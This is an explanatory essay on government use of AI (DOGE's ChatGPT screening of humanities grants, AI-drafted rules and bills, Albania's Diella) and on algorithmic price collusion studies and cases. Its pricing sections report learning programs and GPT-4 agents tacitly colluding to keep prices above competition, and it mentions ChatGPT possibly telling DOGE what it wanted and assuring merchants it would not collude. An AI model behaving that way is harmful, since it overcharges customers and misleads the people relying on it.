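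Better evidence about a system in actual use comes from child protection in a Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, covering more than 4,000 children, in which teams deciding whether to investigate reports of possible abuse saw a risk score for some families and not for others. When teams had the score, children were about 30% less likely to end up in hospital with an injury. Such injuries are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and one county may not be typical. But random assignment and the use of hospital data make this much stronger evidence than an agency's report that its staff like the software.

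Both models predicted events that other people recorded, a missed court date or a hospital visit, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS treated a mismatch between records as if it were debt or fraud. The Colorado score was also only advice, so a team that saw a high score still had to discuss the family, and nothing happened automatically if the parents didn't answer a letter.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

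Amsterdam tried to learn from the childcare scandal when it built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city did much of what critics of such systems usually ask for. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and left out nationality, gender and age. They consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and advocates, and the council opposed the whole idea.

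The developers left nationality out of the model, but when they tested it on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, probably because other information about applicants gave clues to their background. The developers adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data until the gap nearly disappeared, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications.

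The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also selected more applications for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones that deserved it. The city dropped the project in November 2023.

One pilot in Amsterdam can't prove that a fair fraud model is impossible, though some people take it as proof. The model learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations, a small number for detecting something uncommon, and those investigations covered people whom officials had already found suspicious. A city with better data might succeed. The pilot is stronger evidence that testing on old cases can miss unfairness, since the model looked fair on them but turned out to be unfair on new ones. It also shows that a government can abandon a system early, when it has tested the system against its own staff and doesn't yet depend on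 it for savings.

### Counting the systems

Nobody knows how many systems like these governments use. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) reports that Canada's public register covers 400 uses of AI in federal institutions. It also cites a recent EU analysis of 250 cases, in which governments used AI mainly to improve public services, less often to improve their own management, and rarely to help with policy decisions. In the United States, the number of registered uses at major federal agencies more than doubled in one year, according to the 2024 inventory cited in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026).

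Some of this growth may come from agencies filling in the forms more diligently, since official registers can leave out many systems. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that Britain's register had contained only 33 records that January, although many more bodies were using or testing AI. In the Netherlands, where the childcare scandal had given the government strong reason to keep a good list, the Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government in 2024. Few of them were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use.

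The number of systems is also a poor guide to how many people they affect. A chatbot that gives a town hall's opening hours and a fraud system that accuses 40,000 people may each be one entry in a register. Dedyaev compared 30 American cases and found that federal agencies mostly used AI for surveillance, enforcement and other forms of control, while cities used it more for everyday services. He chose the cases to look for patterns, not to represent the whole country, but they suggest that a register should at least record what a system can do to someone.

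The biggest gap is probably simple software. Robodebt only had to divide the income in a tax record by the number of fortnights, so a register limited to AI could leave it out. The EU analysis has a related weakness, since it would be easy to classify such a system as improving services or management, even though the averaging rule in effect changed who was entitled to benefits. To find a similar system in a register, a reader would need to know what rule the software applies, how many people it has affected, and what happens to people who don't open the letter they are sent.

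## How far does AI already shape laws, regulations and spending?

Australian officials chose the averaging rule behind Robodebt, and their software applied it. With a chatbot, an official can ask a question in plain English about each case and adopt the answers, without choosing a rule first. Two employees of DOGE, the American cost-cutting effort, did this in March 2025 with grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. In early April, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

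### How ChatGPT helped to end humanities grants

The public knows an unusual amount about this case because grant holders and scholarly associations sued, and the government had to hand over emails and spreadsheets. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who heard the case, used these records to reconstruct what happened.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant made since Joe Biden took office in 2021 as high, medium or low for its connection with DEI and related subjects, or "N/A" if it had none. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and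 "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to end among those the staff had rated N/A. He pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and later admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

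ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws and for a whaling museum's new pavilion. It linked a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans to DEI, but not a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

The agency normally takes much longer to decide who gets a grant. Outside experts review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens gives its advice, and the chair decides. The agency rarely ended a grant. One senior official could remember only a couple of cases in about twenty years, and those involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

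Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and sent the list to the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, who did not know a chatbot had written the explanations. On 1 April, McDonald asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name under them and sent them from addresses outside the agency. One philosophy professor said she had taken leave from teaching because her grant required it, and DOGE ended the grant partway through the year.

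It is harder to tell how many grants ended because of ChatGPT's answers, since many would probably have ended whatever it answered. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40. On the lists, 1,057 grants were marked as related to DEI, and DOGE cancelled about 420 without that mark. A grant without the mark had less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving. McDonald testified that the aim was to get as close as possible to a "clean slate".

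This fits Broughel's prediction that AI would help officials justify decisions they would have made anyway. But ChatGPT also affected what counted as DEI. Trump's orders did not mention concert recordings, and nobody at DOGE seems to have decided independently of ChatGPT that preserving them was DEI. ChatGPT's answer became the official reason for ending that grant, so it set a small part of the policy, although people had chosen the goal.

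### Why the court didn't accept that ChatGPT was to blame

The government's lawyers suggested that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, since Fox had used it only to bring out each grant's context. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, made a connection with DEI the criterion and then adopted the answers. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

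Fox had also defended some of the answers under oath. ChatGPT had linked to DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which Black Americans were killed during Reconstruction, because of the event's effect on Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying the film was "focused on a singular race". McMahon compared the government's argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of cases invented by a chatbot and then blames the chatbot. She held that the harm came from the government's use of the answers, so the government could not treat ChatGPT as an "independent, intervening actor".

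She ruled against the government on three grounds. It had violated freedom of speech by ending grants because of the views it saw in them. It had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment by using race, religion and sex to choose which grants to end. And DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given that authority to the agency's chair.

These grounds would apply equally to a decision made without AI. If Fox had read every application himself and ended the same grants for the same reasons, he would still have lost. If McDonald had made the decisions with ChatGPT's help, he would have had more authority than Fox, but he still could not have ended grants because of their viewpoint. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) concludes that chatbots are tools and that officials remain responsible for how they use them. Officials who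 discriminate rarely leave clear evidence, but Ascher notes that ChatGPT made the discrimination easier to prove here because it wrote down the reason for each classification.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answers DOGE wanted and given them. Chatbots tend to please their users, but nobody tested this explanation in the case. The question's wording alone could explain many of the answers, because almost any humanities project relates "at all" to culture, identity or inclusion. A fairer test would have given ChatGPT a definition of DEI and compared its answers with those of people who had read the applications.

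The judgment requires the government to withdraw the termination letters and forbids it to end the grants again on similar grounds. It does not order immediate payment, and grant holders may have to sue in a different court to enforce a right to the money. In 2025, McMahon also dismissed the claims about closed programmes and lost staff. The associations appealed against that dismissal, according to ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026).

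ChatGPT's role could easily have remained secret. The termination letters cited the president's agenda, and neither they nor the 27 documents the government first gave the court mentioned AI. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the evidence of how Fox had used ChatGPT, only after McMahon ordered a fuller search. Most people who receive a government letter cannot force such a search.

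### Repealing and writing regulations

The Trump administration has also used AI on regulations, the detailed rules that agencies make under laws passed by Congress. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy proposed using AI to cut regulations in November 2024, before Trump took office. Ascher writes that DOGE and other agencies have since tried to use language models to undo large numbers of rules with hardly any human oversight.

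The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built a tool to search about 200,000 federal rules for those that the law no longer required, and hoped to eliminate half of the 200,000. The housing department had reportedly used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. Ten officials working on nothing else would each have had about 45 minutes per section to read it, find the law behind it and judge whether the tool was right. That might be enough time to review an obsolete reporting form, but not a rule about who qualifies for housing.

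Agencies have used AI to write rules as well as to find rules to repeal. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the transportation department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

An agency usually can't adopt or repeal a regulation just by accepting a model's output, because the change still has to go through public comment and possibly court review. So the formal decision stays with the agency's leaders. Ascher thinks language models could help officials review research or find weaknesses in a draft, but only if officials can meaningfully check the work. He warns that a rule nobody has properly thought through may not survive in court.

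This legal check is slower than the software. It works only if someone sues, and it depends on knowing what the agency did. Bridget Dooling found that agencies use AI to write regulations without saying which ones. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In the grants case, the written record eventually exposed the government's reasons. An agency that had learned from this could ask a chatbot for reasons that sound more lawful, which would make the record much less useful to a judge.

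### Bills that lawyers had to repair

In Congress, AI is more likely to write the first draft of a bill than to decide whether it passes. House members' staff and outside groups have been asking Claude and ChatGPT to write bills. These drafts then go to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn proposals into legal text. The lawyers complain that fixing the drafts takes longer than writing a bill from scratch (Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*).

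Some of the errors would be easy to miss. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, AI sometimes defines "state" as only the fifty states, which could shut Washington, D.C. and tribal nations out of a federal programme. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that AI could not determine whether money should take the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a family's tax bill, but a $1,000 deduction saves the family only $220 if it pays tax at 22%. A $1,000 grant could also reach a family that owes no tax.

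The lawyers can correct a wrong definition only if they know what the bill is for. Some staff who bring them AI drafts reportedly cannot explain this, because they could produce the text without learning the subject. If a lawyer asks whether the member wants a credit or a grant, the staff may pass on an answer from the same chatbot.

In June 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, published a summary of an amendment that still contained the words "Claude responded:", according to Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*. Luna said her staff had used AI to correct a draft and had not edited the result.

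The evidence about how common AI-drafted legislation is in Congress comes mostly from eight current and former officials, some of them anonymous, who spoke to Politico and are quoted in Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026). They probably notice bad AI drafts more often than good ones. Realtid reports that requests to the congressional lawyers' office rose by 72% in two years, but AI may account for only part of the increase. According to Babel's *Politico*, a Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting, neither chamber is confirmed to have voted on a bill written entirely by AI.

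Congress also has more specialised tools. The Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, built the "Byrd Bot" to check drafts against a Senate rule that keeps unrelated provisions out of certain budget bills. The House's own Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change existing law. If it can't locate where a change belongs, it returns an error. This makes it safer than a chatbot that inserts a plausible but wrong citation, because the lawyer knows something needs fixing.

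In Canada, the government of Alberta announced that it would use AI to help draft its Whisky Act, a bill about what distillers may sell as Alberta whisky. Opponents of the bill therefore know to look for errors that AI might have introduced, and elected members still have to vote on it. But the bill is short and an easy test, so success would be only weak evidence that AI could draft a tax code, in which one definition can affect hundreds of other provisions.

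### Albania's AI minister and the Emirates' target

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Diella, which has the face of a woman in traditional dress, had started as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them "100% free of corruption".

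When software chooses who wins a public contract, bidders can still bribe the people who set its criteria. Suppose a city wants ten buses and lets software choose the cheapest bid that meets its requirements. An official who wants a friend's company to win can require delivery within thirty days, knowing that only this company has ten buses in stock. The software will then correctly choose the friend's company. To prevent this, someone independent would have to check the requirements as well as the winner.

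In December 2025, prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the agency's own contracts, so it is not evidence that anyone manipulated Diella. But it illustrates the weakness in Rama's plan, because an AI minister depends on the honesty of the people who build and run it.

The government has since said that people will still make the decisions. This differs greatly from Rama's first announcement and makes Diella an adviser rather than a minister. The decree that created the post had already made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a person was legally accountable from the start. Diella could still influence tenders if officials routinely accepted its advice. Publishing its recommendations next to their decisions would be the best way to find out whether they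 do.

The government of the United Arab Emirates wants to move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. It had already announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and update laws, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

The government could meet its target for agents while handing over very little authority or a great deal. Suppose a ministry runs ten services and puts agents into five of them. The agents might only remind people to renew their licences, with officials still deciding who gets one, or they might grant and refuse the licences themselves. Either arrangement could meet a target of 50%, but only the second would give the agents power over applicants. A percentage target also gives ministers a reason to automate whatever is easiest to count, because that raises the figure fastest.

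The Emirates' government has few elected opponents, so it may well move faster than the US Congress or Alberta's legislature. This makes it an important test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that organisations adopt AI slowly. But a fast launch would count against the claim only if the agents then did a large share of the work and officials didn't quietly redo it.

### Advice, summaries and default wording

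AI can also influence policy unannounced, when an official asks a chatbot for help. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. Records released the same year showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. Neither man let a chatbot decide for him, and a minister who consults one may be better informed than a minister who consults nobody. The influence is hard to measure because an official can take an idea from a chatbot and sincerely present it as his own.

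Summaries have a more direct effect, since they determine what officials read. Britain's government has tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and reported that it found nearly the same themes as people did. This is encouraging, but the government was testing a tool it had built, and agreement on the main themes doesn't show that the tool catches rare but important points.

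Suppose 1,960 people write that a new safety rule for lifts is too expensive, and 40 engineers warn that it would disable an emergency brake. A summary of the most common themes could be accurate and still leave out the engineers, who make up 2% of the responses, and the minister would approve the rule without hearing about the brake. Officials could prevent this by asking separately for unusual objections and reading a random sample of the originals, although reading more of them reduces the time the summary saves.

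An AI's default wording can become policy because nobody thinks to question it. Suppose a town clerk asks a chatbot for a bylaw on noisy building sites. The draft gives builders 14 days to appeal against a fine, perhaps because many similar bylaws do. The council debates the noise limit but not the appeal deadline, and passes the bylaw. A small builder who is away for two weeks after being fined then loses the right to appeal.

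This matters more if many officials consult the same few models. Suppose 50 towns each ask a different lawyer whether they may charge a certain fee, and each lawyer has a 10% chance of being wrong. On average, five towns will make a mistake, and someone may notice that the other 45 do things differently. If all 50 instead ask one model that is wrong on about 10% of such questions and gives every town the same answer, the average number of mistakes is still five. But there is now a 10% chance that all 50 towns make the same mistake, with no town doing things differently to reveal it. In practice, a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, so the towns' answers would match less closely than in this example.

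The dispute over America's April 2025 tariffs shows how hard it is to prove that AI influenced a policy. For most countries with which the United States had a large trade deficit, the new tariff was about half the deficit in goods divided by the value of imports. If America bought $100 billion of goods from a country and sold it $40 billion, the deficit was 60% of imports and the tariff was about 30%. People soon found that ChatGPT and several other chatbots suggested much the same calculation when asked for a simple way to balance trade, and some concluded that a chatbot had produced the formula.

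That evidence shows only that a chatbot could have produced the formula. Dividing the deficit by imports is an obvious shortcut, and people who already knew the answer may have asked leading questions. The US Trade Representative's office also published its own derivation, which multiplies how strongly imports respond to prices (set at 4) by how much of a tariff reaches those prices (set at 0.25). The product is 1, which leaves the simple ratio. The office may have written the derivation afterwards to justify the formula, but that would not show who or what suggested it. The claim that a chatbot did remains a guess because it lacks a record like Fox's spreadsheet, which has the question and the answers side by side.

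### What officials handed over

| Case | What they delegated to AI | What review remained | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US humanities grants | Judging whether grants related to DEI and writing the reasons | DOGE staff could reject any answer, but the government could not name a grant that Fox had kept by doing so; a court ruled a year later | DOGE, without legal authority |
| US federal regulations | Finding rules to repeal and drafting new ones | Checks by staff, public comments and lawsuits | Agency leaders |
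| Bills in the US House | Writing first drafts | Lawyers repair the drafts, and both chambers vote on any bill | Congress |
| Alberta's Whisky Act | Help with drafting | Elected members debate the bill and vote on it | Alberta's legislature |
| Albania's Diella | Choosing the winners of tenders, according to the first announcement | Officials decide, according to the government's later statement | Officials |
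| United Arab Emirates | Half of government sectors, services and operations, as a target | The target does not specify any | Depends on what each agent may do |
| Summaries and chatbot advice | Selecting what officials read, and suggesting wording | Officials can read the originals and change the text, if they take the time | Officials |

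## Can pricing algorithms keep prices high without being told to?

If two sellers' pricing programs settle into tacit collusion, customers pay too much even though nobody asked for that result. When DOGE ended the humanities grants, by contrast, a person had typed the question that ChatGPT answered. If the two sellers had agreed on the same prices themselves, they would have formed an illegal cartel. But antitrust law mostly targets agreements, so without one the sellers have usually done nothing illegal.

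### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose two ferry companies serve the same island. Each earns 10 a month if both charge high fares and 6 if they compete. A company that undercuts the other earns 14 for one month, but its rival then cuts fares too, and both earn 6 a month from then on. Undercutting therefore earns the company 4 more in the first month and 4 less in every later month.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much the company values next month's profit relative to this month's. Keeping fares high forever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + ... = 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping fares high is at least as good if 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

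| Discount factor (δ) | Value of keeping fares high | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 68 |

A company that plans to stay in business passes this test easily, since next month's profit is worth almost as much to it as this month's. But low fares are also stable. If one company charges low fares whatever happens, the other loses passengers by raising its own. To reach high fares, the two companies have to raise them together without discussing it, and each has to expect the other to respond to a cut.

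### How two programs learned to charge more

The current debate goes back to an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits discounted. After each round, the program corrects the cell it has just used:

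new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price charged, π is the profit earned, and s′ is the new situation. The last term is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the latest experience.

Suppose a ferry company's program uses a δ of 0.9 and an α of 0.1, and its estimate for undercutting is 100. It undercuts, earns 14 and enters a price war, where its highest estimate for any fare is 60. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (14 + 0.9 × 60), or 96.8. If the same thing happens every time, the estimate will fall towards 68. The program will then keep fares high, because its estimate for doing so is 100, although nobody programmed it to expect retaliation.

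A program can learn only about prices it tries, so it starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates.

Calvano and colleagues put two of these programs in a simulated market, where customers could buy from either seller or not at all. The programs chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the one a monopolist would charge. Each program stored only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 225 possible situations, and its table had 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters and normally ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

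They measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means the sellers earn as much as they would as a single monopolist. If the ferry companies each earned 9.4, their gain would be (9.4 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 85%. The average gain in the main experiment was also 85%, and it stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

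High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs could overcharge by mistake. To test for collusion, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, typically by about 13% if it had been charging 1.78, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money more than 95% of the time. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profits, the profit gain fell to 16%. Rounding prices up to the nearest one available could by itself produce a gain of 12%.

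The programs also kept prices high under conditions that usually make collusion harder. In early laboratory experiments with people acting as sellers, two sellers often colluded tacitly, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did. The programs' average profit gain fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

### Punishment or habit?

In this simulated market, prices nearly always return to their usual level from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues found this in 92% of sessions and interpreted it as the programs resuming cooperation after a punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same thing in 914 of them. They drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if prices recover from any disturbance, their recovery after a price cut is not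 evidence that the programs punish price cuts.

Calvano and colleagues considered a version of this objection. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which seemed hard to explain as a mechanical return to normal. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to raise its price, the other still cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, a pattern they credit Epivent and Lambin with finding first. They accept that a punishment rule could in principle respond to any departure from the usual price. Still, starting a price war because a rival raised its price would be a very odd way to keep prices high.

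Their most damaging result came from fixing one program's strategy and calculating the best possible response to it. A single-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano's team would have predicted, but the best response earned 17.5% more on average. The programs kept prices high because they had never found this better strategy, not because anything deterred them from using it.

This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that both programs were already playing a best response in about half of the sessions and gave up very little in the rest. Training may explain some of the difference, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts and used something closer to the original procedure for only five pairs.

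Customers pay the same high price whether punishment or habit explains it, but the explanation matters for how long the price will last. If it is habit, a seller with better software could profit by breaking it. Even replacing one program might lower prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately and stopped them from learning further, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%. In a similar test by Calvano and colleagues, where the programs kept learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% but recovered most of the way in under a tenth of the original training time.

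Prices can also rise when software ignores competitors. Suppose a bakery that raised its prices by 10% on its own would lose 30% of its customers, but would lose only 5% if the bakery across the street did the same. If the two tend to raise prices at the same time, software that ignores the other bakery's prices will record the 5% loss, estimate that customers hardly care about prices, and recommend another increase. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work on such "collusion by mistake". *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions in which firms that estimate demand with a flawed model charge too much, even if their algorithms aren't exactly synchronised.

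### From slow learners to language models

Q-learning is probably too slow for most shops. At the midpoint of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, a session took an average of 850,000 rounds, or 97 years if prices change once an hour. They argued that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their software in simulations first. They also said that millions of rounds might take only days in financial markets, though such markets would need a different model. More advanced algorithms may learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that one class of them learned to collude much sooner in the same market, but only in some runs.

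Large language models avoid the delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Each copy received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, and the copies could communicate only through their prices. Within 300 rounds, they were consistently charging more than the competitive price.

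How high the prices were depended on seemingly harmless wording in the instructions. One version told the model not to do anything that would "undermine profitability", while the other said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were too high with both, but the version about profitability led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an earlier round and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. This is good evidence that the notes affected prices, but avoiding price wars may explain only part of the result, since 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mentioned price wars. The models also tended to follow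 each other's prices up and down, which is consistent with either reward and punishment or simple copying.

The results held when the researchers added random changes, made the sellers unequal, mixed different kinds of pricing software or used the newer GPT-5.2. But Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out much of the complexity of real ones. A real supermarket, for example, sells thousands of products, its costs change, and its competitors may run promotions that its software has no data on. They report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, which makes the question practical but doesn't show that those tools collude.

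A careful merchant might ask a chatbot whether using it to set prices would lead to collusion with other sellers. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in 2024, it said no. Several merchants could each get this answer, let the chatbot set their prices in good faith, and still overcharge their customers.

### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, provides the best-known evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record showed which ones used it. The researchers therefore looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station set its prices. For example, a station that had changed its price a few times a day for years and then started changing it much more often had probably bought software. Most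 of the breaks they found occurred around the time the software became widely available.

Stations that bought software might already have been different from the others. For example, a manager might have bought it because a new road was about to bring more customers, and the road would have raised profits even without the software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict whether the station would adopt the software. A headquarters makes decisions for many stations, so its choice should depend less on conditions at any one station.

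They found that adoption increased margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues found no increase for stations without a local competitor, which should also have benefited if the software simply made stations better at predicting demand. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The increase in those markets was 28%, according to the working paper that Assad and colleagues released that year, before journal publication. If each station had been making 8 cents a litre, that would add about 1.12 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

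This pattern is what one would expect if software weakened competition, but the researchers could observe only prices, not the software, so they couldn't tell how it might have done so. The stations' programs may have learned to avoid price wars, or a supplier may have sold both stations a simple rule for matching each other's prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, wrote in their summary only that the software "may have softened competition". Even so, the results are a reason to think the simulations may apply to real markets.

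### RealPage and its pool of private data

American landlords could send their data to the same company, so they didn't need software that could learn to collude. RealPage sells software that recommends rents. Tenants and prosecutors accused landlords of giving it private information about rents and vacancies and following recommendations that drew on their competitors' data. Suppose three landlords in a town each have empty flats. If they can't see each other's records, each may cut rents for fear the others will cut first. Software that holds all three sets of records can recommend that all three hold off on cutting rents.

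In the RealPage case, prosecutors could investigate the flow of private data and a court could stop it. But a learning program like Calvano's needs only prices that anyone can see.

The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and six large landlords in January 2025. Prosecutors said one landlord had told RealPage that it started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within eleven months. RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Under the settlement described in ProPublica's *DOJ and RealPage Agree to Settle Rental Price-Fixing Case*, the company must stop basing its rent recommendations on private data shared among landlords. It must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it complies. RealPage paid no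 fine and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. North Carolina's case was still active then, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

Renters brought a separate class action. On 15 October 2026, a federal court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. International Business Times UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025* reports that the payments will take account of estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month for a tenant paying $1,500. These estimates are for dividing the money, and no court has ruled on whether the landlords broke the law. The renters' claims against RealPage continue and could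 still lead to a judgment.

### What the new laws cover

American states have started to regulate pricing software directly. California's law, in force since January 2026, bans the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrict competition. The term covers any method that two or more parties use to influence prices with competitors' data. The law also bans using such an algorithm while coercing someone to follow its recommendations. A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out that the law applies to public as well as private data but doesn't define coercion.

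Connecticut went further for housing. According to National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, the state has barred anyone since January 2026 from setting rents or occupancy levels with software that uses competitors' private data to advise landlords. The ban applies even if the landlords never agreed on anything. New York also banned rental software that bases its recommendations on other landlords' data. RealPage challenged that law on free-speech grounds, and Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* reports that the state agreed not to enforce it against RealPage or its customers until a court ruled on the company's request to block it. Under a bill in Congress, courts would presume an agreement whenever companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm, but the bill was still in committee in early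 2026.

Other new laws deal with surveillance pricing, in which a single seller uses personal data to charge some customers more. Maryland has restricted this for food since October 2026, and Connecticut will ban it for most retailers from July 2027. New York already requires sellers to disclose the practice, and its legislature passed a broader ban in June 2026, but the governor had not signed the ban by early September.

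| How prices rise | What the sellers share | How US law treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers agree on prices | A plan | Illegal |
| Sellers use software that pools their private data | Data and a supplier | Open to antitrust lawsuits; some states and cities restrict it for rents |
| Each seller's software learns to keep prices high | Nothing, though each can see the other's prices | Usually legal if there is no agreement |
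| One seller uses personal data to charge some customers more | Nothing | Some states restrict it or require disclosure |

The ferry companies would probably escape all of these laws if each built its own program. If they bought the same one, the program might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but a passenger who sued would still need evidence of an agreement or coercion. That evidence might not exist, because each company had only told its program to make money.

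This is a problem for the view that existing incentives and laws will keep AI useful to people. Both ferry programs could do what their owners asked and stay within the law, and the islanders would still pay more than they would under competition. This could happen without anyone at either company choosing the higher fare or even noticing that the programs had stopped competing.

Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulation of the market, which they could never do with a human manager. But a test for retaliation alone could be misleading if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that programs can overcharge without deterring anyone from undercutting. Regulators might do better to measure how far prices stay above an estimate of the competitive price, and to check whether prices fall when one seller changes its software.

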